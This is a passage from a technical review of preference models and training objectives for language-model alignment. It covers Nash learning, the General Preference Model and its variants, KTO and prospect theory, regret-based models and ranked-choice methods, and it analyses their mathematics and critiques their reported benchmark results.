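Preferences that change in response to the policy are a more serious problem. People may enjoy a turn of phrase the first time and tire of it once a model uses it in every answer. The win rate of a response then depends on what the policy has been producing, and an equilibrium computed from last month's comparisons may no longer be an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in being able to keep a preference model between rounds and add new data, but this works only if the old comparisons still describe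 what people want.

### Whether mixing serves minorities

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences, and Liu and colleagues say that it preserves minority preferences. But the equilibrium is not always mixed. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

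It can even treat a minority worse than a Bradley-Terry reward does. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A > B > C and 49% rank them B > C > A. A beats both rivals 51% of the time, so the equilibrium always produces A, the last choice of almost half the population. B has an average win rate of 74.5%, against 51% for A, so a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data ranks B first. B is everyone's first or second choice. (How badly each method can do on average welfare is a separate question, which depends on how strongly people hold their preferences.)

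When the equilibrium mixes responses, its proportions need not match the sizes of the groups. In the example with three types of rater, type 3 makes up 38.3% of the population and actively chooses only y3, but the equilibrium produces y3 just 23.3% of the time. Type 1 makes up 23.3% of the population, but its favourite, y2, appears 38.3% of the time. The weight on a response depends on how raters compare the other two, so a group can gain or lose because of comparisons that don't involve its favourite.

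A mixed policy also uses the same probabilities for every user. In the cycle of three equal camps, each person gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A model conditioned on the user's camp could give everyone their favourite every time.

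## Preference embeddings that can represent cycles

The preference model in Nash learning is usually a pairwise classifier, such as PairRM in the SPPO experiments. It takes both responses as input and scores each pair separately, so it can represent a cycle.

To compare 16 responses, a pairwise classifier has to run 120 times, once for each pair, while a reward model runs only 16 times. Averaging over both orders, to remove the effect of position, raises the classifier's total to 240. Shuffling the order in the training data takes less computation, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it leaves the output highly asymmetric.

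The General Preference Model (GPM) runs the network once per response and produces a vector, or embedding, instead of a score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. This takes about as much compute as a reward model and can still represent cycles.

### Vectors in place of scores

In the simplest version, each response has an embedding with two coordinates, v = (a, b). The score of response i against response j is

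s(i ≻ j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

and the predicted probability that people prefer i is σ(s). Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues write the same formula as ⟨R v_i, v_j⟩, where R is the matrix that rotates a vector by 90 degrees. R is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign.

If both vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j. A response therefore beats everything up to half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything up to half a turn behind. Now place three responses 120 degrees apart:

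A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The score of A against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. B against C and C against A have the same score, because each step is a 120-degree turn in the same direction. Since σ(0.866) = 0.70, the model predicts that 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Multiplying all the scores by 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of the three equal camps.

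Vectors of different lengths can also represent how decisively a response wins or loses. In the earlier example, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. The vectors A = (0.09, −0.2), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2.2) reproduce all three rates. A's vector is short because its comparisons are all close.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every embedding has the form (r, 1), where r is the response's reward. The score is then r_i − r_j. All the vectors end on one horizontal line, so they cannot surround the origin, and no cycle is possible.

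The full model uses 2k coordinates, which amount to k separate planes, and adds up the scores from each:

s(i ≻ j) = Σ_l λ_l(x) (a_il b_jl − b_il a_jl)

An additional output layer, the scale gate, computes the weights λ_l(x) from the prompt. The idea is that different planes can capture different qualities, such as correctness or style, and the gate sets their weights for each prompt. Two people who ask the same question get the same weights, because the prompt is the gate's only input. GPM therefore pools its raters, as Bradley-Terry does, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate lets the model adapt to different users' preferences.

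### How many planes it takes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any set of preferences among n responses, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. The proof gives each response its own plane. In plane l, the first coordinate is 1 for response l and 0 for every other response. The second coordinate of response i is half the log-odds that l beats i. Planes i and j then each contribute half of the correct log-odds to the score of i against j.

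This construction is effectively a lookup table. A second theorem halves the number of planes, but that still means 50 planes for 100 responses, and the experiments used only one to four. In practice, GPM assumes that a few planes are enough to explain people's preferences. This is a much weaker assumption than a scalar reward, but neither theorem shows that it holds.

The implementation also scales every embedding to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded and training stable. The vectors in the proof do not have length 1, and neither do the vectors (r, 1) that give Bradley-Terry, but adding one more plane solves this. If each response has coordinates (p, 0) in that plane, with its own value of p, the plane adds nothing to any score, so p can make all the lengths equal. The vectors can then be scaled to length 1, and the gate can restore the scale of the scores. With a single plane and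 unit vectors, the model can only approximate Bradley-Terry, and only when all the vectors lie within a small arc.

GPM lacks one advantage of a pairwise classifier, which can process two answers together and detect where they contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues compare GPM only with Bradley-Terry, so their results don't show how much this matters.

### Training a policy on the scores

General Preference Optimization (GPO), the training method that accompanies GPM, closely resembles SPPO but replaces each response's average win rate with its average score ŝ:

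(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − ŝ(y ≻ π_t)/β)²

These scores are log-odds, which IPO avoids because they have no upper limit. GPM's unit vectors keep them bounded, but using log-odds instead of preference probabilities as payoffs still changes the game the policy plays.

Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. With win rates as the payoff, the Nash equilibrium policy chooses C 71% of the time and A and B about 14% each. With log-odds as the payoff, it chooses C 85% of the time and A and B 7.5% each. A policy that always answers B beats the log-odds policy 55% of the time, so GPO's target is not a Nash equilibrium of the original preference game. The two games have the same equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner, because the winner has a positive score against every rival.

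### Results on constructed cycles and RewardBench

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly.

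Zhang and colleagues describe this as random guessing by Bradley-Terry, but the range of possible accuracy is narrow. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one link wrong, so a reward model can reach at most 67% accuracy. The datasets were also small, at 216 to 363 examples, and the models trained on them for 50 epochs. Accuracy was measured on the training datasets, though with different comparison pairs. The test confirms that GPM can learn cycles when the data contains them. It doesn't measure how often raters produce cycles, and the evidence discussed earlier on that question is thin.

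RewardBench is a more realistic test, in which a model picks the better of two answers to a prompt. After training on about 80,000 comparisons, GPM averaged 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the gap was much smaller, with GPM at 91.9% and Bradley-Terry at 90.6%. The GPM figures are for the best of four embedding sizes, chosen by their scores on RewardBench itself, but the smallest embedding, with a single plane, still beat Bradley-Terry, scoring 80.3% and 91.4%.

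### Longer answers after training

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after the last round. "2B" and "8B" refer to the size of the preference model.

| | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
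|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

GPM had the higher raw win rate in all twelve comparisons across the three rounds, but the lower length-controlled rate in ten of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may capture the value of comprehensive answers, which length control penalises. The simpler explanation is that the policies learned to write longer answers and the judge rates longer answers higher. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy with the longest answers scored 7.54 out of 10, below both its Bradley-Terry counterpart (8.26) and the untrained model (8.03).

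They also tried a version of GPO whose loss corrects for length. After one round, the length-controlled win rates were effectively tied, at 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry.

### Cycles or capacity

GPM's gains on RewardBench cannot come from predicting cycles, because each test item compares one good answer with one bad one, so a reward model could in principle get every item right. GPM might still benefit indirectly if conflicting preferences in the training data distort a Bradley-Terry fit. The gains might also come from GPM's more flexible output layer or from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline.

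There is good evidence that Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry baseline was weak. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both the Bradley-Terry model and GPM. With the 2B base, Bradley-Terry scored 79.8%, five points more than Zhang and colleagues had reported, and GPM's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2. With the 8B base, the lead was 0.7 points. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues divided every model's scores by 0.1 inside the loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues' stated Bradley-Terry loss has no such factor.

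The remaining lead is about as large as the effect of minor design choices. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scale gate, the unit-length rule or both from the 8B model, its average ranged from 90.2% to 91.6%, compared with 90.6% for Bradley-Terry. Testing a reward model with a similarly enlarged output layer would help separate the effects of cycles and capacity, but neither paper reports such a test. On present evidence, the ability to represent cycles explains little or none of GPM's advantage on ordinary benchmarks.

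### Separating ranking from cycles

Huang and colleagues raise a different objection. People's preferences may contain a cycle and also a response that beats everything in it, and a single plane cannot represent both. The vectors in a cycle have to surround the origin, but a response can only beat vectors that lie within half a turn ahead of it. They describe this as GPM entangling ranking with cycles.

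Two planes are enough for many such cases, with the cycle in one and the dominant response's advantage in the other. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles leave none free to represent a dominant response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it uses a cycle copied into every plane, and the same cycle would fit in one plane with a larger scale. The claim is true for some more complicated cycles whose exact scores need every plane, but the limitation is less general than the proof suggests.

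Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary reward to the GPM score:

s(i ≻ j) = r_i − r_j + s_GPM(i ≻ j)

If the three responses 120 degrees apart each have a reward of 0, a fourth response with a reward of 2 beats each of them at least 73% of the time, because the GPM term with a scale of 1 stays between -1 and 1. The cycle among the three is unchanged. Mathematically, HRC is a GPM with one plane reserved for the reward.

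The justification for HRC is a game theory theorem that any set of pairwise scores can be split into a ranking and a remainder. A response's place in the ranking depends on its average score against all responses, and the remainder averages zero for every response. Huang and colleagues call the ranking the transitive component and the remainder the cyclic component.

The names "transitive" and "cyclic" are a little misleading. In the example where A narrowly beats B and C, and B easily beats C, the average log-odds are 0.13 for A, 0.67 for B and −0.80 for C. The transitive component therefore ranks B first, although A beats B. The remainder is a perfect cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.73. These preferences have a large cyclic component even though they contain no Condorcet cycle, and ignoring that component would put the wrong response first.

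Training does not necessarily produce this split, either. The GPM part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average zero, but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the GPM part may also represent some of the ranking.

### What HRC adds in practice

On artificial data with a three-way cycle and a dominant fourth response, all the models first learned to recognise the dominant response. This raised accuracy to about 75%, because half of the pairs include that response and guessing gets half of the others right. A GPM with one plane then failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. HRC learned faster than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy.

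The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. The table shows the best result for each model. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model must usually pick the best of four answers.

| | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, 8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

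HRC leads by a small margin in every row. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers, where the 8B version scored 74.5% and both rivals scored 73.5%. The reported percentages imply 102 such questions, so the 8B version's lead is one question.

For training policies, they propose Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which runs SPPO with a preference model that changes between rounds. With the default setting, the score in round t is

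(1 + 1/√t) × reward difference + (1 − 1/√t) × GPM score

In round 1, the reward difference has a weight of 2 and the GPM score has a weight of 0. By round 3, the last in the experiments, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. After three rounds with the 2B preference models, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 44.8% for HRC with DSPPO, 43.0% for HRC with plain SPPO, 40.3% for GPM with SPPO and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. Answers were only about 3% longer with HRC and DSPPO than with Bradley-Terry.

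Huang and colleagues attribute this to learning a general ranking before the finer cyclic preferences. But their best method gave the cyclic part less than half its normal weight throughout. When they reversed the schedule with the 8B model, starting training with the GPM score alone, the win rate fell to 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for fixed weights and 41.9% for the default schedule. These results are at least as consistent with the policy benefiting mainly from the reward.

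### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPM's planes to stop a policy from exploiting a single quality such as length. Its method, GPRL, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

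GPRL generates eight answers and, in each plane, calculates each answer's average score against the other seven. It then divides the scores in each plane by their standard deviation, so that every plane has the same spread, and adds up each answer's scores across the planes. This prevents a plane that tracks length from dominating the total just because its scores are large.

This also means that GPRL no longer optimises the preferences that GPM predicts. Suppose a group has only two answers, A and B. One plane favours A by 0.5 and the other favours B by 0.02, so GPM predicts that 62% of people prefer A. After rescaling, the planes cancel out, so A and B receive equal credit. Larger groups make such an extreme case less likely, but the method can still amplify a plane that contains mostly noise.

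It is also unclear what the planes represent. Umer and colleagues associate them with qualities such as factual accuracy and safety, but their main runs gave all the planes equal weight. With equal weights, replacing the coordinates in two planes with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The preference data therefore cannot determine which quality belongs to which plane, although GPRL's results depend on how the qualities are divided among the planes.

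Even so, the reported improvement is large. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. GPRL's answers were also 15% shorter. With a single plane, GPRL scored only 44.2%. One plane can already represent a cycle, so most of the gain must come from using several planes. Rescaling all three planes together instead of separately gave a win rate of 52.3% and answers about 30% longer than GPRL's.

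GPRL also guards against drift during training by tracking how much of the variation between answers comes from each plane. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of the planes whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. With this safeguard, the win rate was 56.5% after both three and five epochs. Without it, the win rate was 52.8% after three epochs and 47.8% after five. Umer and colleagues do not report a run in which only the KL penalty changes, so the stronger penalty may account for some of the difference.

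The comparison with Bradley-Terry also somewhat overstates GPRL's advantage. Umer and colleagues compared the methods at the third epoch, after GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward had already peaked. GRPO also had no equivalent of GPRL's safeguard, although GPRL without the safeguard still led by 11 points at that stage. GPRL's answers were half as long as GPO's, but this is less impressive because GPRL's training capped every answer at 512 tokens.

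## Prospect theory and regret as models of the rater

GPM and HRC allow preferences to form cycles, but they still treat each vote as a noisy measurement of how much better one answer is than another. Psychologists have found that people systematically deviate from this assumption, and some training objectives try to build those deviations into the loss. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) borrows from prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. Regret-based methods assume that raters judge a series of actions by the quality of the decisions, not only by the rewards that followed. Ranked-choice methods model how people pick from more than two options.

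### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. According to the theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, such as what they have now. A loss weighs more than an equal gain. Sensitivity also diminishes away from the reference point, so the step from winning $100 to winning $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. One formula captures all this, for an outcome z and a reference point z₀:

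v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Winning $100 then has a value of 57.5, and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. Take a gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80% and otherwise loses $100. On average it pays $60, but its value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or about 20, which is also the value of a certain $30. Someone with these median parameters would give up the gamble for any sure payment above about $30. (The full theory also says that people distort probabilities, which this calculation ignores.)

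### How KTO uses it

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned the value function into a training loss. Gambles pay in dollars, so they first needed a substitute for money. They chose the log-ratio that also appears in DPO:

r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This implicit reward r measures how much more likely training has made a response. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the reference policy. A response counts as a gain if its reward is above that average.

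The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which is also steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides. The value of a response is

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value. These two weights replace the loss-aversion coefficient λ. A larger β makes the value level off sooner.

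Each KTO training example needs only a prompt, a response and a label of desirable or undesirable, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are enough. To use existing comparisons, KTO labels every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. This is crude because the winner of a pair may still be a poor answer.

Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ = 2. A desirable response has a reward of 12, so training has made each token of a 200-token response about 6% more likely on average. Its value is σ(1) = 0.73 and its loss is 0.27. An undesirable response with a reward of 5 has a value of σ(−0.3) = 0.43 and a loss of 0.57. The second loss is larger because training has raised the probability of a bad answer by more than average. Further training raises the first reward and lowers the second. If the desirable response's reward and the reference point both rise by 3, its loss stays at 0.27.

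Computing z₀ properly would require fresh samples from the policy at every step. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that people's reference points are biased too, towards examples they have seen recently, but that doesn't mean people share the bias in KTO's estimate.

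### What KTO does with disagreement

The loss also implies a rule for raters who disagree. Suppose a share q of raters approve of a response. Writing z for r − z₀, its expected loss is

λ_D q(1 − σ(βz)) + λ_U(1 − q)σ(βz)

The expected loss falls as the response becomes more likely if λ_D q exceeds λ_U(1 − q), where q is the share of raters who approve of the response, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad labels. With equal weights, KTO therefore promotes any response that more than half of raters approve of. Loss aversion raises the required majority, to 69% if bad labels weigh 2.25 times as much as good ones.

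For pairs of responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO with equal weights always shifts the odds towards the response that the majority prefers. DPO stops after a fixed shift in the odds, which can leave the less popular response more likely if the reference policy strongly favours it. KTO has no such stopping point, but this also means that a 51% majority shifts the odds in the same direction as a 99% majority. If only two responses are possible, the policy that minimises the loss always produces the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that many theories of fairness would reject this outcome.

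When three equal camps of raters have preferences that form a cycle, each response wins as often as it loses. KTO's upward and downward updates to each response then cancel out, so the policy stays at the reference, as it does with a Bradley-Terry fit or IPO.

### The KTO experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran their main comparison on two model families that are now old, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and the first Llama (7, 13 and 30 billion). They trained on three public preference datasets, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the target answers from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models that skipped fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent further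 turns of the conversation. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

KTO also worked with imbalanced data. The researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, raised λ_D to compensate, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full dataset. In another test, they trained Mistral-7B with KTO on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with human ratings, and kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. This model beat the target answers 63% of the time. With all the data, DPO did so 60% of the time and KTO 65%. The margins of error are about 4 points, so the KTO model trained on less data tied with DPO. Human judges saw a larger gap between the models trained on all the data. In 214 comparisons for each model, they preferred KTO's answer to the target 73% of the time and DPO's 62%.

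The most useful experiment here changed parts of the loss. It started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with DPO's curve (−log σ) | 42.5% | 43.2% |
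| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, bad examples count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, good examples count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

KTO's advantage was not universal. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2 and DPO 36.5. Later runs by the same team also qualify the claim that KTO can do without supervised fine-tuning. Skipping it made little difference to Llama-3 8B, but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 32% on BBH with fine-tuning and 20% without. (The two runs also used different values of β.)

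### Whether KTO's success supports prospect theory

Of prospect theory's claims, loss aversion has the least support in these results. KTO weights good and bad examples equally by default, so its default has no loss aversion. Counting bad examples double, the setting closest to the human value of 2.25, lowered both scores in the table. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is mild loss aversion in reverse, though they suggest giving the bad ones more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

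The reference point helps somewhat, but the KTO paper advises setting it to zero when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable examples. Diminishing sensitivity matters most, and its benefit has a simpler explanation than psychology. An example's effect on the policy is proportional to σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which shrinks towards zero at both extremes. For a desirable response with βz = −5, which the policy scores as very unlikely to be good, KTO gives a weight of 0.007, while DPO's curve gives 0.993, about 150 times as much. KTO therefore nearly ignores examples whose labels strongly conflict with the policy's scores, and many of those may be mislabelled. A bounded loss would have this benefit even if raters did not think in terms of gains and losses. The drawback, which the paper concedes, is that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but correct.

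Prospect theory also describes a different task from rating text. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between uncertain sums of money. A rater reads finished text, which involves no uncertain outcome, and never sees the log-ratio that KTO uses in place of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one for text. Their experiments measure how well the trained models perform, which tests the loss function but not whether raters have the value function it assumes. A direct test would estimate the shape of raters' value functions from their judgments.

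The same doubt applies to their broader category of "human-aware losses". A loss qualifies if it is a weighted average of some non-decreasing function of the reward minus a reference point. DPO qualifies, with the losing response's reward as the reference point. So does the clipped loss of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Two methods in the category did at least as well as two outside it at every model size, and significantly better from 13 billion parameters. But the definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so even a linear function qualifies, as in the version of KTO that collapsed on BBH.

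### Humanline

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the part of prospect theory that KTO left out: people tend to give extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, and moderate outcomes less. In the paper's example, someone treats a 20% chance of the best prize as if it were 30%, and a 60% chance of a middling prize as if it were 50%. *Humanline* assumes that people distort the probabilities of a language model's possible outputs in the same way, and argues that training should use the outputs in those perceived proportions.

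They offer this as a reason training on fresh samples from the policy usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, because fresh samples come closer to what people think the model would produce. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which engineers introduced to keep training stable, is a limiting case of their sampling rule.

The humanline recipe works with DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k steps, the reference model becomes a copy of the policy from the previous step. The recipe also limits each token's probability ratio π/π_ref to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh samples produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on fixed data. The humanline versions closed this gap using the fixed data alone, and the GRPO version ran more than six times as fast as ordinary GRPO with fresh samples. On mathematics problems,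 Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 59% accuracy both when it generated new samples at every step and when it used the humanline changes and generated them 64 times less often.

This is a valuable engineering result, but it gives little evidence about perception. Most of the improvement comes from copying the policy into the reference model, a step that doesn't follow from probability weighting. The paper justifies this step by saying that people's standards move as the model improves, but SPPO also uses a moving reference without appealing to psychology. The success on mathematics also fits the theory poorly, because a program rather than a person checked those answers. The paper responds that mathematical reasoning still takes place in human language. It openly states its main assumption, that a distortion found with a handful of money prizes has the same shape for text, and says that measuring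 the distortion directly over so many possible outputs is intractable.

### Regret instead of reward

Regret-based models come with better evidence about people. They apply to behaviour over several steps, such as a robot's movements or an agent's work on a long task. A rater watches two segments of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption is that the rater adds up the rewards within each segment, a sum known as the partial return:

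P(A ≻ B) = σ(Σ rewards in A − Σ rewards in B)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters instead judge how far each step falls short of the best available one. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could expect from situation s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the highest after taking action a there. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and

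P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

The regret model keeps the Boltzmann-rational rater and changes only the quantity the rater compares, but it assumes that people can recognise good decisions.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But A has a regret of 0, while B has a regret of 4. B leaves the robot seven steps from the goal after it has already taken two, so its best possible total falls from −5 to −9. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose A, which seems much closer to how people would actually choose.

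The two models also treat luck differently. A lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 1% chance of paying $50, so buying one loses 50 cents on average. If the ticket wins, the buyer is $49 ahead, and the partial-return model predicts that raters will prefer buying. The regret model still predicts that they will prefer not buying, though with only a 62% probability.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best behaviour, while comparisons based on partial return may not be. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. If it earned one point per step instead, it should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Yet the difference in partial return between any two segments of equal length would stay the same, so the comparisons could not distinguish the two tasks.

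### The evidence from human raters

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching 50 online participants to steer a delivery van around a grid with known rewards and penalties. The participants then gave 1,812 preferences between short routes. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the two models gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of 57% and 54%, respectively. The regret model fit better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

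The researchers also used the preferences to learn reward functions. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though both models always did with large amounts. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to follow the regret model or the partial-return model. Showing people each route's regret or partial return moved their preferences towards the model based on that quantity, and so did training them to calculate it. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a smaller effect, but it still shifted choices significantly towards partial return,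 with only nine participants in each group.

In a second test, participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another. Training in regret had no significant effect on their choices, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. But the regret model fitted the choices of people without that training better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return. So regret seems to be the more natural way to judge behaviour, at least in simple grid games. Instructions can still change what a rater's vote means, so the right preference model for a dataset depends partly on its labelling guide.

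For single answers to a prompt, the regret model becomes Bradley-Terry. Both answers start from the same situation, so V\* cancels, and if nothing follows, Q\* is just the reward. DPO's formula stays the same. Conversations are different because one answer affects what comes next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that standard RLHF chooses each reply for its own score and ignores later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it is correct if raters judge by regret, because the score then already accounts for later turns.

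### Contrastive preference learning

Training a reward function under the regret model is expensive, because V\* and Q\* change whenever the reward does. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this in much the same way as DPO avoids a reward model. They work with the negative of regret, known as the advantage. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness with weight α, the best policy satisfies

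advantage of action a in situation s = α log π\*(a|s)

The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace regret, and the loss becomes

−log σ(α Σ log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − α Σ log π(a|s) over the other)

The full version also discounts later steps. Suppose α = 1 and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted preference is 0.4/0.5 = 80% and the loss is 0.22. DPO is the special case in which each segment has one action and both start from the same situation.

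Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison per segment and direct readings of the robot's state, it beat earlier methods on five of the six. With camera images, it performed about as well as the main competing method, which learns a reward first, but it used less than a quarter of the parameters and trained in 10 hours instead of 16.5. An expert program had labelled the data according to regret, so these results show that the algorithm works when its assumption about raters is true.

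Tests with real human preferences gave mixed results. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each, the method clearly beat the reward-based alternatives on one, roughly matched the best on two, and fell far behind on the last (48 against 77). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the last dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on the raters.

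### Choosing from more than two responses

Raters often see several responses at once. The InstructGPT team collected full rankings and split them into pairs, while many academic projects keep only the best and worst responses. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) instead use the whole choice. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, inserts DPO's implicit reward into a statistical model of how people choose from a set. It handles feedback given as a single favourite or as a ranking of the top few.

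The multinomial logit model describes a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 who chooses from more than two responses. For rankings, it works like the Luce model, with exp(r) as each response's weight. The odds between two responses therefore don't depend on what else is in the set, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If raters choose A twice as often as B when shown only those two, they also choose A twice as often as B from a set of ten.

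Near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose half of people prefer A and half prefer B, and a third response, A', is a reworded copy of A. People who prefer A split evenly between A and A', so those two get 25% of the votes each and B gets 50%. A multinomial logit fit to those votes gives B a reward 0.69 above A's, although A and B tie head to head. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained policy would produce B more than 99% of the time. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, avoids the error here because every pair is a tie. Several samples from one model are often near-copies of each other, so the error could occur in practice.

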